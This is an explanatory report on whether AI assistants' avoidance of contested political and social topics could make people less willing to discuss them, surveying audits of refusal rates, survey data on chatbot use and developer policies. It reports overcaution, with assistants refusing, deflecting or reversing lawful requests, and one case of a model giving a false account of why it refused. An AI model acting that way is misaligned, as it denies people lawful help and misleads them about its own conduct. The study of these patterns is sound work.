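# Could AI assistants that avoid contested topics change what people feel able to discuss?

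## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek are general-purpose systems that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them about politics, religion, sex, war and history. On some of these topics, the assistants refuse to answer, change the subject, or reply too vaguely to help. The worry is that someone who keeps getting these responses might come to think of the topic as off limits, and then bring it up less with friends, relatives and colleagues.

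In the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at Princeton University had 160 people in five states send questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts. One of the questions was "Who should I vote for in the Senate race in Texas?", preceded by a line about caring most about the cost of living. People ask each other this before every election, but ChatGPT almost never answered it directly. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice. Some of the other replies had substance, and some leaned towards one party through what they emphasised.

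The Texan might conclude that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does not want to be blamed for swinging an election, that a machine should not choose senators, or that no one can answer the question well for a stranger. The Texan could also conclude that asking someone how to vote is a bit improper and that such questions are best kept private. Only that last conclusion bears on how the Texan talks to a neighbour, and the missing recommendation fits all four equally well.

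Assistants do not always avoid contested topics, either. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates. The Princeton researchers give the example of a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. ChatGPT gave a neutral reply when its memory of earlier conversations was off, but recommended the Democratic candidate when it was on. If users do learn from an assistant what people may discuss, they are getting rather inconsistent signals.

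### The terms

A *contested topic* is a lawful subject, such as abortion, on which many people in a society disagree, openly or in private. The worry therefore excludes an assistant's silence about how to make a nerve agent. *Avoidance* is any response that withholds the substance asked for on a contested topic. It is a *refusal* when the assistant says openly that it will not do what the person asked, and a *deflection* when the assistant changes the subject, answers vaguely or alters the task without saying so. For example, the assistant refuses if it tells the Texan that it cannot choose for them, and deflects if it offers only general tips on comparing candidates. Users can easily miss a deflection, and those who do can hardly draw a lesson from it.

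A *perceived norm* is what a person believes others think or find acceptable, which may differ from what those others actually think. The *opinion climate* is a person's impression of which views are common and which are gaining or losing ground. A person can see a view as common but discussing it as unwelcome. For example, a Texan may feel sure that most of their neighbors support one candidate and that they dislike talking about it. *Self-censorship* means withholding an opinion because one expects bad consequences for voicing it. A person who stays quiet because they are bored or have no opinion is not self-censoring.

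*Pluralistic ignorance* is when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found it among university students, who on average were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. The *spiral of silence*, a theory the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974, describes one way this can happen. People who feel outnumbered keep quiet because they fear isolation, which makes their view look rarer than it is and leads more of them to keep quiet.

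Noelle-Neumann's theory needs some adjustment before it applies to assistants. It describes a view that loses ground while its rival grows louder. An assistant that will not recommend a Senate candidate withholds the recommendation from supporters of both parties. If this influenced users, both sides would probably go quiet on the whole subject, with neither winning. For only one side to fall silent, assistants would have to avoid that side's questions more than the other's, or the avoidance would have to influence that side's supporters more.

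### The claim in four steps

Spelled out, the worry is a chain, and each link can break while the others hold.

1. **Assistants avoid some contested topics.** They have to do it often enough, and across enough subjects, for ordinary users to run into it. If they withheld only voting recommendations and discussed everything else fully, there would be little for anyone to learn from.
2. **Users notice, and either take the avoidance as a sign of what is acceptable or go without arguments they would have used.** These are separate routes, and only one of them needs to work. A user who puts the refusal down to cautious company lawyers learns nothing about the neighbours. A user who types the same question into a search engine gets the arguments anyway.
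3. **They then speak less to other people.** The effect could also run the other way, since a voter who gets no recommendation from ChatGPT may ask a sister instead. And plenty of people believe that others dislike a subject and raise it regardless.
4. **The losses add up across a society.** One person's silence at dinner has to go unfilled by the rest of the table, and enough tables have to be affected for the range of views that people hear to shrink.

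No published experiment appears to have randomly varied an assistant's avoidance and then measured what people think others accept, or what they go on to say. Researchers can directly observe how assistants respond by sending them a fixed set of prompts and counting the replies (an *audit*). Most of the evidence on what users infer from avoidance, and whether they then talk less, comes by analogy from older cases such as censorship and surveillance. These analogies can show that a mechanism exists, but not how strong its effect is when an AI assistant avoids a topic.

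Blaming avoidance for a loss of discussion also requires showing that people would have talked more if the assistant had answered. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, made a similar point about the quality of election advice when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that one has to think about the alternative, as most voters are unlikely to spend hours in the county clerk's office. An assistant that avoids politics can't reduce political discussion for someone who never talked about politics. And an assistant that answers everything might replace a conversation with a friend, in which case it could reduce discussion between people more than an evasive one would.

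### Two neighbouring claims

People tend to confuse the claim about silence with the claim that assistants move people towards particular views. Potter and colleagues in 2024 and Lin and colleagues in 2025, both cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project, found that conversations with chatbots may sway voters' opinions. The Princeton researchers tested for slant by sending each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off, then having two AI models rate every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, a small shift of roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote in this study, so an assistant's answers can favour one side even when it doesn't recommend a vote.

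The other related claim is that assistants deprive people of information. For its 2026 report *AI and Elections*, the States United Democracy Center, a US organisation that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common voter questions. It found the answers incomplete and inconsistent, and the systems directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, a short report for the polling organisation Pew Research Center, Haner (2026) reports that 57% of people who get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. Such failures could do real damage without making people less willing to talk. For example, a voter given the wrong registration deadline may miss the election and still feel free to complain about it.

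Missing information adds to the worry about silence only when it leaves people without arguments they would have used. Even then, the worry holds only if those people also hold back around others, so a test has to measure their willingness to voice their opinions. Persuasion would show up as changed opinions, and lost information as poorer answers to factual questions, but learned silence could occur without either.

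### How many people ask

The size of any effect depends partly on how many people take contested questions to an assistant. In a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, 49% said they ever use a chatbot, and about a quarter use one daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Searching for information is the most common purpose (42% of all adults), and 13% said they use chatbots to get news. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over.

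Election use is much rarer, at least on Pew's count. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, puts it at 8% of adults, from a survey of 5,273 people between 12 and 18 October. According to a local news report on the same survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), about three quarters of that group wanted candidates' positions on issues, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That 40% is around 3% of all adults, so the Texan's question is not a common one.

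The Princeton researchers compare Pew's figure with a far higher one, 40% of adults, from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, two US civic organisations. They attribute the difference to how the question is asked, though their article does not give the wording behind the 40%. Pew's question, asked about three weeks before the vote, covered only current use of chatbots and one set of elections. It would not count people who had asked a chatbot only about an earlier election, or who first asked about this one on the eve of polling day.

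Other surveys show how much wording alone can change such a number. *Views on AI in elections* (2026), by the polling firm Verasight, found in April that roughly 56% of 1,000 adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. As many as 44% therefore do so at least occasionally, which is close to the disputed 40%, though the question was not about a particular election.

Pew's own questions about news show the same thing. The 13% from February came from a yes-or-no question. In August Pew offered four answers, and Haner reports that 3% of adults said they get news from chatbots often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never. In total, 35% gave an answer other than "never", nearly three times the February figure. Growth over those six months cannot explain most of the gap, because the four-answer question had already produced 25% in 2025. Apparently, many people who would answer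 no to a yes-or-no question will choose "rarely" when it is offered.

The stricter figures are more useful for judging the worry about silence. Someone who has asked a chatbot about politics once has met with avoidance at most once, which is unlikely to change their idea of polite conversation. The 8% for elections and the 15% who get news from chatbots at least sometimes are closer to the group that could pick up a habit. The share who get news from chatbots rose from 9% a year earlier, but only 1% of adults call chatbots their preferred way of getting news.

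Search engines reach more people than AI assistants do. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai, discusses a poll in which 62% said they would rely on Google Search to learn about candidates, and many of them may see an AI-written summary above the results. These summaries probably matter less to the worry, because when none appears, the page still shows links and does not look like a refusal.

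If half of Pew's 8% encounter avoidance, and one in ten of those people read it as a sign of what is acceptable to discuss, that would be 0.4% of adults, or about a million Americans. The half and the one in ten are both invented, and either could be several times too high or too low. Verasight found that 63% of adults said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them decide which candidate to vote for, which is one reason to suspect that one in ten is too high. People who already think a chatbot should stay out of that decision may see a refusal as appropriate for a machine, not as a sign that the topic is unacceptable.

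But the 8% covers only elections. Pew's list of uses has no entry for religion, sex, war or history, so people who ask about those subjects are counted among the 42% who search for information, and these surveys don't show how many there are. Pew also found that 10% of adults, and about one in five of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Some of those conversations presumably touch on things people find hard to raise with anyone else, and an assistant's reluctance to discuss them might matter more than its reluctance to discuss a Senate race.

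## How often do today's assistants avoid contested subjects?

Any estimate of how many people might learn from an assistant to stay silent depends on how often it avoids their questions. Auditors have measured this many times, with results ranging from almost never to always. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, found that Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download, withheld its own view in all 900 of its answers about abortion. *Poli-Bias* (2026) found that the same model fully refused only 0.7% of prompts about international conflicts. Mistral Small 3.2, from the French company Mistral AI, withheld its view on abortion 78% of the time and refused none of the conflict prompts.

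Both studies appeared in the late summer of 2026 and used the same two models, so the models can't explain the gap. Timoneda asked for an opinion and counted a balanced survey of both sides as a refusal. *Poli-Bias* asked for analysis, which a model can give without taking a side. Differences like these explain most of the disagreement between audits, so a headline rate means little unless readers know what the audit asked and what it counted as a refusal.

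### What the user asks for

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, told GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat text from Wikipedia pages matched to 421 social issues. Of these issues, 401 came from the Pew Research Center's research topics and 20 from a study of censorship on the Chinese web. In the summer of 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the model, so a sensitive subject alone seldom triggered a refusal. These rates are best read as a floor, because repeating a text is about the least a user can ask, and hardly anyone asks an assistant to recite an encyclopedia.

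Someone preparing for a difficult conversation might ask an assistant for the arguments behind a position. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI Models* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025), a study for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tested each of eight models with 64 lawful but controversial prompts. The subjects included transgender athletes, reparations for slavery's legacy of racism, and who is responsible for the war in Ukraine. Six of the models answered all 24 prompts that asked what arguments people give for a view. The two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, answered 79% and 75% of them. All the arguments they refused to give concerned subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs.

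This counts against one version of the worry, in which people go without arguments they would have used. The leading models of 2025 would supply those arguments to anyone who asked for them in that form, at least in English and outside the subjects Beijing censors.

The other 40 prompts asked for a Facebook post promoting a view. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 58% of the posts, GPT-5 wrote 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 85%, though all three had answered every request for arguments. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote all of them. Each model was given each prompt only once, so chance could easily explain a gap of a few points between two models, but it is less likely to explain a fall from 100% to 58%.

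SpeechMap, a volunteer-run project, tests this kind of request on a much larger scale by asking models to compose contentious speech. It has collected 569,000 responses from 269 models. By its latest scoring, 63.6% of the responses did what the prompt asked, 28.3% refused and 7.4% were evasive. These averages include many small and outdated models, so the differences between laboratories are more useful. Mistral AI has overtaken xAI at the top of the ranking. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, is 20th, with a score of 39.3 out of 100 on an index that gives most weight to a laboratory's recent releases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 29% of the requests, while Grok 4.20 completed 98.2% in its reasoning mode, which works through a problem before answering. The prompts are provocative by design, so Claude is likely to turn down a smaller share of ordinary requests, such as explaining a tax proposal.

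Models are most reluctant to answer when the user asks for their opinion. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, sent ten models seven requests about governments and leaders around the world. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers 13,524 responses. The Board required a yes or no answer to three of the requests: whether a leader had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against the leader, and whether the user should support the leader. The models refused these requests 41% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were the most reluctant, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models almost never refused.

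Timoneda's audit used later models and more realistic conversations, 7,500 of them across five topics. A scripted user chats for a while, usually revealing a political leaning, then asks a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 withheld a view in 7% of its answers. Among the other models, the share was 76% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 85% for Grok 4.3 and 92% for Claude Opus 4.8.

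Timoneda included a question about pineapple on pizza to check whether political caution explains why assistants withhold opinions. When the user had revealed nothing about themselves, Claude and Grok almost always gave an opinion on the pizza and almost never gave one on abortion, so their restraint does depend on the subject. But DeepSeek, Gemma and Mistral withheld an opinion on the pizza about nine times in ten as well, though this figure is uncertain because the two AI models that scored these answers often scored them differently. These three models may be reluctant to claim any opinions when talking to a stranger, and a user who noticed this would have little reason to think abortion was specially off limits.

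### What counts as avoidance

A both-sides answer to a yes-or-no question is the hardest case to classify. The Oversight Board and Timoneda both counted it as a refusal. Gemma's typical first reply on abortion was a long account of the arguments on each side, and the claim that the question has no objective answer appeared only under pressure. A both-sides reply withholds the verdict the user asked for but gives them most of what they would need to discuss abortion with someone else. Timoneda points out that audits that count only explicit refusals tend to find very few. The 92% for Claude and the 100% for Gemma therefore measure how often they declined to take a side, and it would be badly misleading to read them as rates of declining to talk.

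Other methods miss real avoidance. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, identified refusals by looking for typical phrases in short responses, a method that would miss a long evasive reply. They therefore also checked for answers that left out everything essential. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. Another reply, about internet censorship in China, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet according to law. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. Some of these answers will be ordinary mistakes, which is presumably why the models from outside China gave them too.

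An assistant can deflect a request without refusing it. In *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025) had AI models turn 50 headlines from American news sites into 264 opinion questions. They then asked four models to argue yes and no to each question, both as a direct answer and as a social media post. The models accepted every request, but when asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 wrote one arguing "yes" 22% of the time. For example, DeepSeek was asked to argue against preserving $1.1 billion of funding for public broadcasting, but wrote a post calling public broadcasting a lifeline.

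Greene and Shapiro used an AI model to detect the stance of each post. It agreed with human coders 89% of the time, so some reversals may be scoring errors. Such errors can't be the main explanation, because the same scoring gave reversal rates of only 3% for Gemini and 6% for Grok. The choice of questions matters more. One required a post arguing that event organisers need not always put safety first, which few people believe, so a model that doesn't argue for it is not avoiding a contested topic. Reversals were much rarer in direct answers, where all four models took the requested side more than 90% of the time.

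Even with fixed definitions, results depend on the scorer. SpeechMap recently replaced the AI model that grades its responses and regraded the whole collection. About 5% of the verdicts changed, nearly all into or out of the "evasive" category. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score dropped from 34.9% to 29.0% on the same text. Graders agree fairly easily on refusals but not on deflections, and there is no reason to think ordinary users find deflections any easier to recognise.

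### The model and the app

Most auditors send their prompts through an API, the interface that software developers use to reach a model directly. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton points out that people who use ChatGPT or Gemini get something different, because the consumer products add hidden instructions, tools for finding information, and memories of earlier conversations. Even with memory off, the model often has access to the user's full name and rough location.

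xAI raised one Grok model's SpeechMap score from 77.9% to 97.9% just by rewriting its hidden instructions. The Oversight Board also instructed the models it tested to follow the user's instructions exactly, and it switched off the cloud providers' content filters. Both choices should make a model more compliant, so people using an app built on the same model might get more refusals than the Board did. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tried 12 of their prompts by hand in each company's chat interface and saw no significant difference from the API, but with so few prompts they could have missed a small or moderate difference.

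The Princeton audit avoids the problem because its questions went through people's own ChatGPT accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation, both with memory on. This is probably the best figure for what real users encountered in late 2026. It seems at odds with Timoneda's result for GPT-5.5, which took a position on abortion in over 90% of its answers. But the two tests used different products, different questions and probably different models. OpenAI's systems may be willing to answer whether something should be legal but leave the choice of whom to vote for to the voter.

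None of these audits sampled the questions people really ask, so their rates don't measure how often assistants avoid subjects in ordinary conversations. Political scientists wrote the Princeton questions, and Greene and Shapiro's came from headlines. For elections, Pew's survey gives a rough idea of what people ask. Most election users wanted candidates' positions, which models usually provide. The 40% who wanted help choosing were the most likely to meet avoidance, and some of them would have been content with general tips. The share assumed earlier, half of election users, therefore looks somewhat high, though not absurd.

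### Countries and languages

The Oversight Board's main finding is that models are more likely to refuse to criticise a government if it enforces laws against such criticism. The Board asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or don't enforce them. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the permissive ones. After adjusting for the model, the place and the target, the Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The confidence interval is wide (2.75 to 27), presumably because the test covered only ten places.

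All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where such flyers are legal. An Australian planning a protest outside the Chinese embassy would thus get less help than one protesting against the British government. How much less depends on the model:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
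| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 is fairly cautious about all governments, while Llama and Gemini 3 Pro are cautious almost only about restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Flash behaves quite differently from Gemini 3 Pro, although the same company makes both. Nearly every model refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks, perhaps because people use flyers to organise.

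Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump and one against King Charles in all five attempts, but never wrote one against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it declined to write one against President Erdogan of Turkey, it said, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." That was false, but a user who asked only about Erdogan would have no way of knowing.

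Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It has robust protections for speech, but Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests about its leaders and institutions, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% for Taiwan and 7.5% for the other four. Local law can't explain these differences. The models may be responding to how delicate a subject seems in their training text, but the Board did not test any explanation.

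When asked for an opinion, models refused 41% of the time for both groups of countries, but the answers they did give differed. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's usable replies about China's leaders and institutions were favourable, and every one said that people should not protest against them. Counting only refusals would make it look like one of the most open models in the study.

Pan and Xu put each of 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models 100 times. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. Apart from DeepSeek, the Chinese models date from 2023, so their rates are out of date. The questions came largely from events and people that the Chinese authorities had censored, and the Chinese models refused the 30 milder ones much less often. DeepSeek would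 probably refuse everyday questions from someone in Beijing, such as one about housing policy, less than a third of the time.

Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered less than where the model came from. Language can matter more in other cases. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. The Oversight Board, Greene and Shapiro, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues all tested only in English. Their rates could be far too low for people who use assistants in Russian, and may not hold for Arabic or Turkish.

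### Subjects, viewpoints and users

*Framing the Narrative*, a September 2026 audit that gives models a short biography of an invented user, covers Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which are among the newest models with published refusal rates by subject, as well as Gemini and the Llama models. The three closed models, which only their makers can run, each refused most often on abortion. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the time, Gemini 30% and GPT-6 Luna 17%. Claude Haiku refused only 4.5% of the time on Gaza and 2.5% on Ukraine. The Llama models refused mostly on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and rarely on climate, healthcare and gun control.

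The subjects on which people can get an assistant's opinion therefore depend on which assistant they use. DeepSeek V4 Flash usually withheld its view on abortion but gave one on Catalan independence, while Claude Opus 4.8 withheld its view on both. The models withhold their views much less often on questions that science or morality has largely settled. Timoneda found that most of them took a firm position on climate change and Nazism regardless of what the user believed. None of the rates above is specific to religion or sex, arguably the hardest subjects for people to raise with each other.

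Assistants can also treat countries unevenly when asked about international conflicts. *Poli-Bias* tested whether seven models treated one country differently from another by giving them paired versions of the same prompt. The most reluctant model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, fully refused 22.2% of the prompts and partly refused another 21.2%. In 18% of the pairs, it refused one version and answered the other. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B fully refused a similar share of prompts, 21.1%, but answered only one version in just 3.8% of the pairs. Qwen users are therefore more likely than GPT-OSS users to get an answer about one country and a refusal when they ask the same question about its rival.

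Some assistants avoid one side's questions more than the other's, which matters for a spiral of silence, but the side they avoid more varies. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 withheld a view from conservatives somewhat more often than from liberals. Grok 4.3 showed no difference, and Gemma refused everyone.

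An assistant's response also depends on which viewpoint the user wants to argue for. In Greene and Shapiro's study, GPT-4o reversed four of the five posts that should have argued against free speech principles. It also reversed six of the eleven posts on campaign finance that should have answered "yes", including some saying that Elon Musk should face consequences if he funded Democrats. DeepSeek reversed posts accusing China of destabilising the Middle East. The reversed positions were not consistently left-wing or right-wing. Some topics had as few as five questions, so these results are examples more than rates.

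Whether an assistant refuses can also depend on parts of a user's identity other than their politics. *Framing the Narrative* found that the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and older model, varied by 17 percentage points with the invented user's race and by 13 with their ideology. A user who is refused can't tell from a single conversation that the assistant would have answered someone else, so if they draw a lesson about what is acceptable, they will probably assume it applies to everyone.

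### The trend since 2024

Models became much more willing to handle controversial requests between 2024 and 2025. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ran a smaller version of their test in February 2024. Between then and September 2025, the share of prompts accepted rose from 36% to 73% for Anthropic's model, from 46% to 91% for Google's and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI's. The change was greatest for Facebook posts, where Claude wrote none of those requested in the first test and 58% in the second. The later test had more prompts, so the different questions could explain part of the rise, but they are unlikely to explain why Anthropic's and Google's rates roughly doubled.

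Other evidence from 2025 supports this. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2% in Llama 4.

In 2026 the direction is less clear. Grok 4.20 completed only 62.6% of SpeechMap's requests with reasoning switched off, far below xAI's usual scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 50.7%, and the later but smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 29.0%. The two Claude models belong to different product lines, so the drop is weak evidence that Claude is becoming more restrictive. But Claude Haiku 5.5's 72% on abortion shows that heavy avoidance of a mainstream subject continued into the second half of the year.

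The older tests of arguments and Facebook posts offer no baseline for opinions, so Timoneda's high rates could be a rise, a fall or no change. The safest reading is that assistants often refused to discuss controversies in early 2024, but now mostly lay out the arguments and decline to choose between them. The remaining outright refusals are concentrated in certain companies, subjects and countries.

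What assistants refuse to discuss can also change without notice. Dai and colleagues' system, AI Watchman, repeats the same test automatically, and it detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing far more material about Israel. In early September GPT-5 started refusing to repeat text about medication abortion, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send abortion pills by post. Dai and colleagues can't say whether the two are connected, though the timing is suggestive. Someone who first asked about the pills that September could easily have mistaken a refusal that began only days or weeks earlier for a long-standing rule.

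## Why do developers have assistants hold back, and what speaks for it?

An assistant's avoidance can start at several points, from its training text to the app on someone's phone. Developers intend some of it and produce the rest by accident, and users usually can't tell which kind they are seeing.

### Where avoidance comes from

A language model first learns by predicting enormous amounts of existing text, so it learns little about subjects that the text leaves out. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left little about protests on the Chinese web, which Chinese developers draw on for training. Missing text can't explain much of why assistants avoid abortion or American elections, since people have written plenty about both.

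Next, the developer trains the model on ratings of its answers. People, or another AI model following written guidelines, judge which answers are better, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those. If raters mark down every answer that might offend someone but rarely mark down a needless refusal, training favors refusals on topics such as abortion, even if nobody has written a rule against discussing them.

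Developers also use written policies in training. Anthropic trains Claude with a long document about its intended values, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that this document directly shapes how Claude behaves. The company then adds instructions that users don't see. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), every conversation on Claude.ai starts with explicit instructions on political neutrality. Businesses that build products on a model can add more, such as an instruction for a bank's help assistant to stay out of politics.

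Developers can also run separate filters, often smaller AI models called classifiers, that check messages for signs of prohibited use. A filter can block an answer that the main model would have given.

### How a rule about harm reaches lawful questions

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for threatening messages to election officials. The model might learn to refuse threats, or it might learn to refuse angry messages about election officials, since both rules fit the training examples. In the second case, it would also refuse to help someone write a furious but lawful letter about a closed polling station, which the developer didn't intend.

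OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave unexpectedly in new situations. Röttger and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2023 with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a program). Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright.

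Filters can produce the same problem when harmful messages are rare, because even an accurate filter can then block more harmless messages than harmful ones. As an invented example, if 100 of 100,000 messages about an election are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 95 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones.

A company could accept more harmful answers in exchange for fewer needless refusals, but its incentives often favour caution. A bad answer about an election can lead to bad press or a lawsuit, while a needless refusal usually just annoys one user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its three goals. Companies also face political pressure. When Anthropic publicised its work on political neutrality in November 2025,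 Fortune (2025) noted that the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". A company in that position benefits from looking neutral, but it also benefits from not looking evasive, and customers can leave an assistant that refuses too much.

### Why outsiders can't usually find the cause

The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* assessed eight developers and found that none discloses its training data or how it rewards answers during training. Published policies also leave gaps. OpenAI's Model Spec covers the model but not the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement.

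Researchers can partly identify why a model refuses by downloading it and running it without hidden instructions or filters. Any refusal that remains must come from training, though they still can't easily separate the effect of the original training text from that of the ratings. They can't remove the instructions or filters from a closed product like ChatGPT. xAI could trace most of one Grok model's reluctance to its hidden instructions only because it could rewrite them. When GPT-5 suddenly stopped repeating text about medication abortion, outsiders could see the date of the change but not whether OpenAI had altered the model, its instructions or a filter.

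OpenAI has promised never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. The promise covers only one layer, and only intentional changes.

### What the companies say they want

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec opposed avoidance. Under the heading "No topic is off limits", it called refusing to discuss a polarising subject "itself a form of agenda", because refusing implicitly endorses the status quo. In one example, a user asked for the story of Tiananmen Square. The Model Spec ruled out both a refusal that suggested another topic and a deflection that cheerfully described the square's cultural importance but left out the 1989 massacre.

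The same document told models not to take a stance on most moral questions by default. For example, a model should explain the laws and the competing views when asked whether euthanasia should be legal, but it should say that slavery is wrong when asked whether slavery should be legal. If a user asks for an argument for one side, the model should normally provide it.

OpenAI made its rule on neutrality harder to override than its rule against avoiding topics. A model could drop its neutral stance only if a user or developer explicitly asked it to, but context alone could override the rule against avoiding topics. An assistant in a children's homework app might therefore steer away from a subject even though nobody had told it to.

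OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026 with one reorganised around five values, including minimising harm and facilitating human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). 林 (2026) reported in a Taiwanese news article, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can still ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't guess which one a user would like. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The 2025 examples are therefore still a reasonable guide to OpenAI's intentions, though their wording is no longer in force.

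Under Anthropic's policy, as of its April 2026 update, Claude should treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour, and help users reach their own conclusions. The company tests this with prompts from across the political spectrum. A model scores badly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

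An assistant could treat both sides equally by refusing both. Anthropic tests refusals separately, using 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 99.8% of the time, but completed only 29% of SpeechMap's requests. The results are compatible because SpeechMap's requests are for deliberately provocative speech on many subjects, whereas Anthropic wrote its test around its own election rules. A developer can truthfully report almost no needless refusals in the area it tests while users encounter many in another.

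Google took a blunter approach in early 2024, when it restricted election questions in Gemini, which told users to try Google Search instead. It is unclear how much of that restriction remains in late 2026. The Future of Free Speech reports that Google and Meta are among the companies that say they are trying to engage with more viewpoints and refuse less often. Meta's best-known statement, that refusals had fallen below 2%, was about Llama 4 in April 2025 and may not apply to its later models.

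So none of these American companies defends a general refusal to discuss contested topics. Much of their assistants' remaining avoidance is intended neutrality, caution about particular uses, or a failure to meet the companies' own standards. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its Spec, partly because the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what they currently do.

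### Where the law requires it

Chinese developers have much less choice. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". Article 4 prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, or harms the nation's image. Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, 238 services completed that registration in 2024.

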